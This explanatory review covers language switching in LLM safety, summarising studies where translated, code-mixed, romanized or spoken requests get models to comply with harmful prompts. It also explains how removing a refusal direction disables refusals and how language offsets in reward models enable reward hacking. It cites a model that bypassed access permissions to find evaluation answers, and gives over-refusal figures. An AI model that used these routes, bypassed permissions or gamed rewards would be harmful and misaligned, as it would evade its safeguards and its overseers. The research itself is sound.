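# Language switching and code-mixing as a route to reward hacking and jailbreaks

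## What do language switching, jailbreaks and reward hacking have to do with one another?

Code-switching is the alternation of languages within one text or conversation. It has become a safety issue for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train and check them mostly in English and a few other widely written languages. A model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply when the same request is written in another language, another script or a mixture, which is one kind of jailbreak. A different problem can arise during training, when developers score a model's answers and reinforce those that score well. If the score depends partly on language, training can lead to a form of reward hacking in which the model learns to change language instead of doing the task better.

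Reward hacking and jailbreaks can both result from too few examples, ratings and tests in a language. But they arise at different times, and showing that one occurs doesn't show that the other does.

### Translation, transliteration and switching

A request can change language in several ways, and experiments on multilingual safety test different ones. The table starts from two harmless English sentences, "The tea is ready. Come and sit," and uses Hindi as the other language.

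| Form | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The whole text moves into Hindi | चाय तैयार है। आओ, बैठो। |
| Transliteration | The language is still Hindi, but in Latin letters | Chai taiyaar hai. Aao, baitho. |
| Switching between sentences | Each sentence keeps to one language | The tea is ready. Aao, baitho. |
| Switching inside a sentence | Words from both languages share a clause | Chai ready hai, aao, baitho. |

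Real messages combine these forms. The last example is both mixed and romanized (written in Latin letters), as is a lot of casual Hindi-English text. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who mix English with Hindi, Urdu, Bengali or Marathi often use Latin letters because typing is easier, whereas Chinese, Japanese and Korean usually keep their own scripts.

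Papers define code-switching and code-mixing differently. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, define code-switching as changing languages between sentences and code-mixing as blending them within a clause, but note that people often use the words interchangeably. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) uses "code-switching" for shifts within a single utterance. A study's choice of term is therefore a poor guide to how its prompts combined languages.

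Winata and colleagues instead measure the mixing in two ways. For a text of N words with P points where neighbouring words differ in language, the switch-point fraction is P / (N − 1). The code-mixing index is (N − M + P) / N, where M is the number of words in the text's most frequent language. "Chai ready hai, aao, baitho" has five words, two switch points and four Hindi words, so its fraction is 0.5 and its index is 0.6. Someone has to label each word's language first, though, and English dictionaries also list "chai". If it is labelled English, the fraction falls to 0.25 while the index stays at 0.6.

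Linguists care about how closely speakers combine languages as well as how often they switch between them. *A Survey of Code-switching* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023) quotes a bilingual child describing her teacher: "Echte Name-si Christa", or "(Her) real name is Christa". The child has attached a Turkish possessive ending to a German noun, which requires a working knowledge of both grammars. Putting a single Spanish noun in an English tweet requires knowing only that word, and the noun may just be a borrowing. Synthetic test prompts often ignore this difference. When Winata and colleagues had language models generate mixed questions, native speakers found the questions more natural if the non-English language supplied the grammar, but models answered better when English did. A test that inserts foreign words into English sentences may therefore overstate how well a model handles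 mixed language.

Mixing languages is ordinary behaviour. According to the 2019 survey, some code-switching can be expected in almost every setting that involves multilingual speakers, including newspaper headlines and teaching as well as casual chat. Doğruöz and colleagues cite India's 2011 census, which counted 26% of the population as bilingual and a further 7% as trilingual. They report that people switch languages to quote someone, soften a message or signal membership of a group, and that fish sellers in an Assam market move between Assamese, English and local languages to suit their customers. A safety filter that treated mixing as a sign of attack would refuse these people's ordinary questions. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and here it would affect bilingual users almost exclusively.

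Models handle mixed-language text less well, which makes safety tests harder to interpret. Winata and colleagues took factual questions in English, produced mixed versions in 16 language-and-script combinations, and found that performance dropped by about 11% on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the strongest model they tested, fell from 40.1 to 36.8. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how much performance the newest systems lose, but the direction fits the wider literature. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 327 studies and concluded that most models still struggled with mixed input. A muddled reply to a mixed prompt may therefore reflect poor comprehension and have nothing to do with safety training.

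### Where English enters training

Researchers describe languages by resource level, the amount and quality of usable data. A low-resource language has little text or labelled data for training. The number of speakers is only a rough guide to resource level. Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025) reports that models underperform for the world's 97 million Vietnamese speakers and do even worse for the 1.5 million Nahuatl speakers. Resource level can also differ between stages of training, because a language with plenty of web pages may have hardly any examples of a model declining a dangerous request.

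In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text, and the network learns to predict what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. English dominates the training text because it dominates the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. These figures give a sense of the starting material, but the shares in training text may differ because developers filter and reweight it.

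In supervised fine-tuning, the base model then learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. This is usually the first stage with systematic examples of helpful replies and refusals. Public datasets for this stage can look very multilingual. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) found 114 languages in the instruction dataset Dolci and 32 in OpenThoughts, a dataset for training reasoning, but such counts treat a language with a dozen prompts the same as English. The study's main focus was cultural content, which it found in 65% of its sample of the pretraining corpus CulturaX, 12% of Dolci and under 1% of OpenThoughts, where about nine prompts in ten were mathematics. This is at best indirect evidence about language, but it shows that a dataset can include many languages and still cover a very narrow range of material.

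Preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. For safety, one answer might be a careful refusal and the other a dangerous set of instructions. English dominates this stage too, and more clearly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively English. *MPO* (2025) had to put 100 pairs from an English dataset through Google Translate to compare safety preferences across six languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* reports that AI providers' safety work outside English also relies on translated datasets, as well as smaller pools of raters.

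A reward model turns those comparisons into a score. In the standard formulation it assigns each answer a number r, and training adjusts the numbers until they predict the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If both answers in every training pair are in English, the data doesn't directly constrain how the score of an English answer should compare with that of a Hindi answer to the same prompt, so the reward model extrapolates. Some developers replace the reward model with an AI judge, a general language model prompted to score an answer or to choose between two.

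In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely in future. Training can be skewed toward English both by the choice of prompts and by a reward model that learned mainly from comparisons of English answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a program that checks the final answer. It suits mathematics and code, where the program can compare a number or run a test. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the working is in English, Korean or both, and whether or not it matches the user's language. Any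 tendency towards English at this stage must come from the problems and from what the policy learned earlier.

Safety research also favors English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages. This gap matters for testing as much as for training, since a developer who looks for failures mainly in English will mainly find failures in English. It matters more because safety training in English does not reliably carry over to other languages by itself, as *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, concludes.

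### A user's search and a training run's search

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while a user varies the prompt, including its language, to find one that works. Gupta and colleagues describe red-teaming research, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Models in that research often complied with mixed-language requests that they would refuse in English. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that receive an unsafe, compliant answer.

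Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting a flaw in the measure, without doing the intended task better. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an example unrelated to language. During an evaluation, a model reasoned that it should find the answers on the internet to maximize its score, and it bypassed access permissions to get them.

A biased scorer is enough to make language switching a form of reward hacking. For example, a reward model might give an English answer 0.4 points more than an equally good Hindi one. That difference is a language offset, the amount by which an evaluator's score shifts with language when the content is the same. A policy replying to Hindi prompts could then gain 0.4 points by writing better Hindi answers or by writing in English, and the training algorithm would treat the two gains alike. Switching to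 English would raise the score but make the answer less useful to a user who asked in Hindi and reads little English.

A jailbreaker searches over prompts while the policy stays fixed. In reward hacking, the scoring rule is fixed and training searches over policies, making some answers more common because they score well, whether or not a careful bilingual reader would prefer them. This can happen without an attacker, even when the prompts are entirely harmless.

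Sparse supervision in a language could lead to both jailbreaks and reward hacking. Suppose a developer collects very few safety ratings in Swahili. The policy then gets little practice at refusing in Swahili, and a user may discover this weakness. The reward model is also trained on few Swahili comparisons, so it may misjudge Swahili answers, and the policy can learn to exploit those errors during reinforcement learning. But either failure can occur alone. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning and no reward model can still be open to a jailbreak in Swahili. A policy could also drift into English on mathematics problems during RLVR and still refuse harmful requests equally well in every language.

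The two claims need different experiments. To establish a language jailbreak, a researcher sends matched harmful requests in several languages to a finished model and compares the answers. To establish reward hacking, a researcher has to show that answers in one language score higher than equivalent answers in another, that the policy moved towards the higher-scoring language during training, and that an independent measure of quality did not improve to match. A scoring difference in the reward model makes reward hacking possible but does not show that it happened. For example, if the policy never answers a Swahili prompt in English, training has no such answer to reinforce.

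Reward hacking during training could cause a later jailbreak. If a reward model undervalued refusals in Swahili, the policy could learn to comply with harmful requests in Swahili, and users would see this as a jailbreak. Researchers could not identify this cause from the jailbreak alone, because a policy that had never learned to refuse in Swahili would behave the same way. To tell the two cases apart, they would need versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, and the reward scores from the training run.

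Many unexpected language changes are neither jailbreaks nor reward hacking. Gupta and colleagues discuss "language confusion", in which a model reverts to a dominant language such as English without being asked. An English reply to a Bengali prompt is a defect, but it counts as reward hacking only if the switch raised the reward and training reinforced it for that reason. If the base model already switched just as often, the more likely explanation is that it was trained on far more English than Bengali.

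Language mixing deserves even more tolerance in hidden reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and users often see only part of that text or none of it. Gupta and colleagues observe that mixed-language reasoning arises naturally in these models and may even help them reason. If a model works through a geometry problem in a blend of Chinese and English and then gives the correct answer in the user's language, it has done the task and earned its reward. That judgement changes if the developer also wants people to be able to read the reasoning. Some developers therefore add a language-consistency reward, which rewards the model for reasoning or answering in a required language. This is another measure that may be flawed.

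## Do models refuse less reliably in other languages, scripts and mixtures?

Most tested models refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English, but the size of the gap varies widely. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with about 1% of harmful requests in English and 53% in Zulu. The choice of model can matter more than the language. In a 2026 test of spoken requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 3% of requests in a single language and 8% in mixtures without English, while the open model Voxtral complied with almost half in every condition.

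Because models also understand some languages less well, the better studies count muddled replies separately from refusals and harmful answers.

### Translated requests

The simplest test is to translate a whole request and see whether the model still refuses. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark into 12 languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Human annotators labelled each answer as complying, refusing or unclear. "Unclear" covered nonsense and replies that only named the language or translated the request. The table shows English and seven of the other languages.

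| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

GPT-4 refused Hmong requests even less often than Zulu ones, but it also complied with fewer of them, because two-thirds of its replies were unclear. It complied with only slightly fewer requests in Italian (three) than in English (five).

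The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is not the rate for any one language. It is the share of instructions for which at least one of the four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani) produced a compliant answer. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, the expected share would be

1 − (1 − 0.531)(1 − 0.431)(1 − 0.289)(1 − 0.160) = 0.84

The observed 79% is close to this, so the instructions GPT-4 would follow varied from one low-resource language to another. An instruction it refused in Zulu could well succeed in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried all four languages would succeed 79% of the time, compared with 53% for a single attempt in Zulu.

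Many of the compliant answers were coherent and on topic when translated back into English, but they were less detailed than GPT-4's answers to a well-known English jailbreak text, which succeeded 56% of the time. An attack success rate counts vague and detailed answers equally, so it may overstate how much practical help the Zulu answers gave.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern using prompts translated by humans. Their dataset, MultiJail, has 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. They tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the same version of GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the answers after they were translated into English. In a pilot, its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

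ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the English prompts. Across the other nine languages, the average was 10.2% for ChatGPT and 6.0% for GPT-4. The rates were much higher in Bengali, at 28.3% and 12.7%. GPT-4's Bengali rate is close to the 13.3% that Yong and colleagues found with different prompts, machine translation and human annotators, which makes it less likely that poor translation caused the gap with English.

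Deng and colleagues also combined the prompts with a widely shared English jailbreak text. In the version of GPT-4 they tested, this raised the attack success rate to 28.3% in English and 40.7% in the other languages. Translation alone had an average success rate of 6.0%.

Newer models differ much more from one another. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Urdu. Native speakers translated 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health misinformation into each language. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. The share of unsafe answers was 1.0% for xAI's Grok-3, 2.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 5.3% for Meta's Llama 4 and 20.7% for GPT-4o mini. Two small, older models did far worse, with 45.5% for Mistral 7B and 49.5% for Qwen 1.5. The newest of the ten models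 date from 2025 and are several generations behind the leading systems of late 2026.

These percentages aren't attack success rates, because a quarter of the prompts were harmless controls and the judge's definition of "unsafe" included misleading answers as well as dangerous ones. Qwen 1.5 gave safe answers to only 4.6% of all prompts. Even if all of those prompts were harmless, it answered only 18% of the harmless prompts safely. Much of its unsafe score may therefore reflect a poor command of the languages.

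In the study, a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is a very strict measure. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 labels would match only 0.84¹² ≈ 12% of the time. The labels also overlapped, because "safe" included appropriate refusals, which had a label of their own. A model could therefore decline in both Hindi and Odia and still count as inconsistent. GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (kappa of 0.64), which would add mismatches.

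The models gave more safe answers in Hindi and Marathi, and more refusals and ambiguous replies in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Having less training data in a language seems to have made these models' behaviour worse in several ways, including weaker refusal.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) assessed the safety of more recent systems in 18 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Turkish but not Bengali or Zulu, where the 2023 studies found large gaps. Good results in those 18 languages would be weak evidence that the systems are safe in the languages where they are most likely to fail.

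### Mixed-language text

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, tested whether mixing languages within a request weakens refusals more than translating it does. They used GPT-4o to blend up to ten languages into each of the same 315 MultiJail prompts. The resulting prompts averaged about eight languages, and a fifth of their tokens (the word fragments a model processes) were English. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5.

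GPT-4o judged separately whether each answer was unsafe, whether it contained a refusal, and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. A relevant refusal counted as understanding, but merely paraphrasing the request or remarking on the languages in it did not. The table compares English with mixed prompts for the six models in the main results.

| Model | Unsafe: English | Unsafe: mixed | Refused: English | Refused: mixed | Understood: English | Understood: mixed |
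|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 29.5% | 98.8% | 52.7% | 94.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 26.0% | 99.2% | 54.2% | 89.1% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 3.2% | 99.0% | 67.0% | 95.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3% | 33.6% | 96.5% | 45.1% | 97.2% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5% | 46.7% | 94.4% | 52.1% | 90.2% | 85.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1% | 43.2% | 96.9% | 53.9% | 91.1% | 70.2% |

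The paper's abstract says that mixing produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English. Its own results imply a larger increase. The average attack success rate for these six models was 14.2% in English and 30.4% in mixed text, so successful attacks more than doubled. (14.2 is 46.7% of 30.4, which may be where the figure comes from.)

On average, refusals fell by 43 percentage points, from 97% to 54%, while unsafe answers rose by only 16 points. The comprehension score also fell, from 93% to 74%, which helps explain the difference, because many of the missing refusals were muddled replies. Qwen 1.5 was an exception. It understood mixed requests better than any other model in the table but also gave the most unsafe answers, so confusion can't account for most of its failures.

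Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes the same difficulty with classifying answers to mixed prompts. A meaningful share of the answers were neither refusals nor clearly harmful, because the model replied in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or produced incoherent text. A test that sorts answers only into harmful and harmless would count most of these as harmless, so a model could appear safer because it failed to understand the prompts. But better comprehension doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. When Yoo and colleagues compared different sizes of the same open models, the larger ones understood more of the mixed prompts and also gave fewer harmful answers.

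English was not always the safest language. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers to 15.4% of the English prompts and 13.5% of the Chinese ones. Claude 3 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of the mixed-language prompts, compared with 13.4% of those in Korean alone. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude 3 on these prompts, since most came from a dataset Anthropic had published. If so, its low rates of unsafe answers in English and mixed text may overstate how well it would handle new requests.

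The choice of judge also matters. Deng and colleagues found ChatGPT unsafe on 0.6% of the English prompts, while Yoo and colleagues found GPT-3.5 Turbo unsafe on 15.4% of the same prompts. The two teams used different releases of the model and different judging rules. Yoo and colleagues counted an answer as both refused and unsafe if it opened with a refusal and then gave dangerous details. GPT-4o's refusal and unsafe rates for English add up to more than 100% in the table, so at least 13% of its English answers must have been counted as both. Comparing languages within one study is therefore much more reliable than comparing rates between studies.

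Hardly anyone writes in eight languages at once, so the headline result is better evidence of how models handle unusual text than of the risks to ordinary bilingual users. A follow-up experiment on GPT-4o and Llama 3 is closer to normal use. Mixing two languages raised the attack success rate above the rate for single-language prompts, and adding more languages, especially low-resource ones, raised it further. However, the experiment used every pair of the ten languages, including unlikely ones such as Italian and Javanese.

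### Native script and Latin letters

The largest test of transliteration is *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), from the same team as IndicSafe. It ran 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages through 12 models, including GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Llama 4, and scored the responses with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. For most prompts, the model had to fill in a structured form stating whether it would refuse, comply or abstain. For the remaining 2,580, it answered freely and software looked for refusal phrases.

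The study reports that nearly 100% of jailbreaks succeeded when models could answer freely, but this figure doesn't measure harmful compliance because the underlying tasks were harmless. The researchers took ordinary material from Wikipedia and surrounded it with the kind of manipulative wording found in jailbreaks, so a model that summarized the passage did nothing unsafe.

The benchmark also included 60 plainly harmful requests, five in each language. When answering freely, GPT-4o failed to refuse 12% of them and Llama 3.3 failed to refuse 21%, with the other ten models in between. The best and worst models differ by only about five requests, which is too few to rank the models, let alone the languages.

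On the structured form, models complied with 75.5% of the wrapped harmless tasks in native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% when lines alternated between the two. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri interpret this as romanization making jailbreaks less successful. The drop could just as easily mean that models found romanized text harder to understand, particularly since the scoring treated a badly completed form as an abstention. They also mention a harmful Odia request that several models answered when it was written in Odia script and often refused when it was written in Latin letters. That would be a real difference in safety, but it is a single example.

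*'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection in Urdu, similarly found that models' judgements were more stable on Roman Urdu, and on Roman Urdu mixed with English, than on Urdu in its usual Nastaliq script. The paper suggests that this is because romanized Urdu shares more words and tokens with English. It treats the finding as tentative because each condition had only one dataset, and the mixed one was labelled for emotion rather than harm. Classifying hateful text is also a different task from refusing a request. The two studies don't support the common assumption that romanized text is automatically a weak point, but they aren't strong enough to show that it is safer.

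### Mixed speech

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested spoken requests on nine models that accept audio. They translated 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, then created mixtures for all ten pairs of the five languages. Native speakers checked the translations and the synthetic speech. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into refusals, compliance and "deflections", meaning replies that neither refuse nor address the request. On a sample of 180 answers, it agreed with human annotators 85% of the time and almost never confused refusal with compliance.

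The table gives the attack success rate for six of the models and the average for all nine.

| Model | One language | Mixed with English | Mixed without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| SALMoNN | 24.8% | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| Voxtral | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Average of nine | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

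Mixing another language with English barely changed the average attack success rate, and three of the nine models did slightly better. Mixtures without English raised the rate for every model except SALMoNN. GPT-4o's rate more than doubled, while the increase was small for Voxtral, which already complied with nearly half the requests. The single-language average includes all five languages, and English was usually the safest, so a comparison with English alone would show a wider gap.

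The results on harmless prompts show that models understood the mixtures less well. Compliance with these prompts fell from 70.9% in a single language to 55.7% in mixtures without English, and deflections more than tripled. But compliance with harmful requests rose. Misunderstanding alone should have lowered it too, so the rise suggests that mixing weakened the refusals themselves. This is better evidence than a falling refusal rate alone, though it covers only five well-resourced European languages in clean, synthetic speech.

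SALMoNN's improvement in mixed speech does not indicate better safety, because the model seems to have refused much of its input without understanding it. It refused 61.8% of harmless requests in a single language and scored under 4% on a standard speech-recognition test.

### Harmless requests and overall rates

A model can have a higher refusal rate in some language because it refuses more of all prompts, harmless ones included. In IndicSafe, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless control prompts in Punjabi, even though it had one of the highest rates of unsafe answers overall. A model can therefore refuse ordinary questions from speakers of a poorly supported language and still answer some dangerous ones.

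Over-refusal doesn't rise steadily as a language's resources fall, either. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured it on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. The open model Olmo refused 47.9% of these harmless prompts in Czech but 6.5% in Amharic.

The instructions around a request can affect over-refusal even more than its language. In IndicJR, GPT-4o refused 65.4% of plain harmless tasks when it had to fill in the structured form and none when it could answer freely. Ceccatelli and colleagues saw a similar jump when they tried to make audio models safer by telling them to restate unclear requests in English and check the speaker's intent before answering. GPT-4o's compliance with harmful requests fell only from 11.1% to 9.7%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 10.8% to 89.3%. A test using only harmful prompts would have shown the small improvement but missed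 the rise in over-refusal.

A developer's overall safety figure can't show whether a model treats languages alike. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests (those with no earlier conversation), and that its over-refusal was among the lowest of any recent model. An average can hide weak refusal in one language. If a test had 950 harmful prompts in English and 50 in Bengali, a model that complied with 1% of the English prompts and 30% of the Bengali ones would have an overall attack success rate of about 2.5%.

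Tests of general ability in many languages don't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers open models that classify content according to a policy the user supplies. Its multilingual test was a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, which OpenAI notes does not directly assess how well the models classify content. Ability and safety can diverge widely. Voxtral, for example, solved 73% of spoken mathematics problems across the five languages in SpeechJBB, but complied with 48% of the harmful requests.

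## Why does safety training in English fail to carry over?

In the open models that researchers have examined, the mechanism for refusing usually still works in other languages, but harmful requests in those languages often activate it too weakly. The best evidence comes from experiments that restored some of the missing refusals by changing a model's internal activity. These experiments don't rule out the other explanations, because a shortage of safety data, weak comprehension or unfamiliar tokens could each cause the weak activation.

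| Explanation | What it predicts | Kind of evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too little safety data in the language | Training on refusals in that language closes the gap | Interventions on training data |
| Weak comprehension | Answers to harmless requests suffer too, and harmful and harmless requests look alike inside the model | One small intervention, otherwise correlation |
| Unfamiliar token sequences | Splitting the same text into different tokens weakens refusals | An intervention on tokens, but only correlation for mixed and romanized text |
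| Harm recognized, refusal not activated | Harmful and harmless requests look different inside the model, and strengthening the signal restores refusals | Interventions on the model's internal activity |

### Safety data and pretraining

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested whether adding safety data in other languages helps. It used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training on English pairs alone did not make refusals reliable in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training on several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on a general-knowledge test. This is causal evidence that missing safety data is part of the problem. However, the dataset covers 12 European languages, which generally have far more ordinary text online than Hausa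 or Igbo.

An older experiment suggests that safety data helps much less when a model barely knows the language. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) started from the base version of Meta's Llama 2, which had no safety training. They translated an English safety dataset into other languages and trained the model on the mixture, first with supervised fine-tuning, then with RLHF. The table gives the share of harmful answers after each stage, excluding irrelevant replies. The high-resource group includes English, Chinese and Spanish, and the low-resource group includes Hausa, Igbo and Urdu.

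| Training | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The base model was almost equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages, so most of the gap appeared during safety training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful share by 20 points in high-resource languages but only 10 in low-resource ones. RLHF then undid much of the progress, probably because of the reward model, which picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than chance.

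Shen and colleagues blamed a lack of pretraining text in low-resource languages. To test this, they repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The share of harmful responses fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages. But it fell by the same 2.4 points in high-resource languages, so the extra pretraining did not narrow the gap.

Translation errors may also have weakened the training, since a fairly small translation model produced the Hausa and Igbo data. The fine-tuned model gave relevant replies to only 28% of the low-resource prompts, so the harmful share covers only a minority of its answers.

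### How to find a refusal direction

To see where refusals break down, researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. At each layer of the network, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, which works like a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for a "refusal direction" in this space as follows:

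1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, and record the activations at one layer and one token position near the end of the prompt.
2. Average each set and take the difference: r = (harmful average) − (harmless average).
3. Repeat this at other layers and positions, and keep the difference whose removal reduces refusals most.
4. Divide r by its length to get a vector u of length 1. A new prompt with activation h then has the score h · u, which measures how far it projects onto the direction.

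For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and that harmless English prompts average (1, 1) and harmful ones average (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt at (x, y) scores 0.6x + 0.8y. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 4, although real models have no such clean cutoff.

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Response |
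|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | Answers |
| English, harmful | (4, 5) | 6.4 | Refuses |
| Language A, harmless | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Answers |
| Language A, harmful | (3, 2) | 3.4 | Answers |
| Language B, harmless | (0, 1.5) | 1.2 | Answers |
| Language B, harmful | (2, 0) | 1.2 | Answers |

The model complies with the harmful request in both languages, but for different reasons. In language A, the harmful prompt scores well above the harmless one but below 4. Adding u to both activations raises the scores to 4.4 and 1.6, so the model refuses the harmful request and still answers the harmless one. In language B, the two prompts have different activations but the same score, so adding enough of u to make the model refuse the harmful request would also make it refuse the harmless one.

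Researchers can also remove the direction by subtracting each activation's projection onto it, h − (h · u)u. For the harmful English prompt, this gives (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12), which scores 0, and the model complies. If removing a direction stops refusals and adding it brings them back, the direction helps cause refusals.

Wang and colleagues tried both on several families of open models, using prompts in 14 languages. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in all 14 languages. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had a similar effect, generally raising compliance to around 90% or higher. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The effect was weaker in Yoruba, where adding the English direction to Google's Gemma 2 lowered compliance from 58% to 28%.

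If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why translated jailbreaks work. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters outside English. Their figures only partly support this. On their measure of separation, where higher scores mean more distinct clusters, Llama 3.1 scored 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Distinct clusters evidently don't guarantee refusals, as in language B above.

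### Harm that a model recognizes but does not refuse

A model "recognizes" harm, in a limited sense, if its activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse) for this in 18 languages. They paired 385 harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar length and structure, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish the two from the activations alone.

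In languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Turkish and Hindi, the probes could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones even where the models often complied. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was at least 0.85. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is "intact but untriggered", because the harm signal lies in a direction that barely overlaps with the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell towards chance in the later layers, so the harm signal itself seems to fade in the lowest-resource languages.

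This evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured activations without changing them, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The paper explains other changes of language differently, proposing that romanization destroys the harm signal while code-switching disrupts how a model identifies the language. But its probe and separation results are for ordinary translations, so those proposals rest mostly on differences in attack success rates.

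Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, computed a single harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and tested it in 13 others. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts far better than chance, even in low-resource languages such as Amharic and Khmer, but harmful prompts in those languages scored lower on it. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and lower-resource languages needed more of it.

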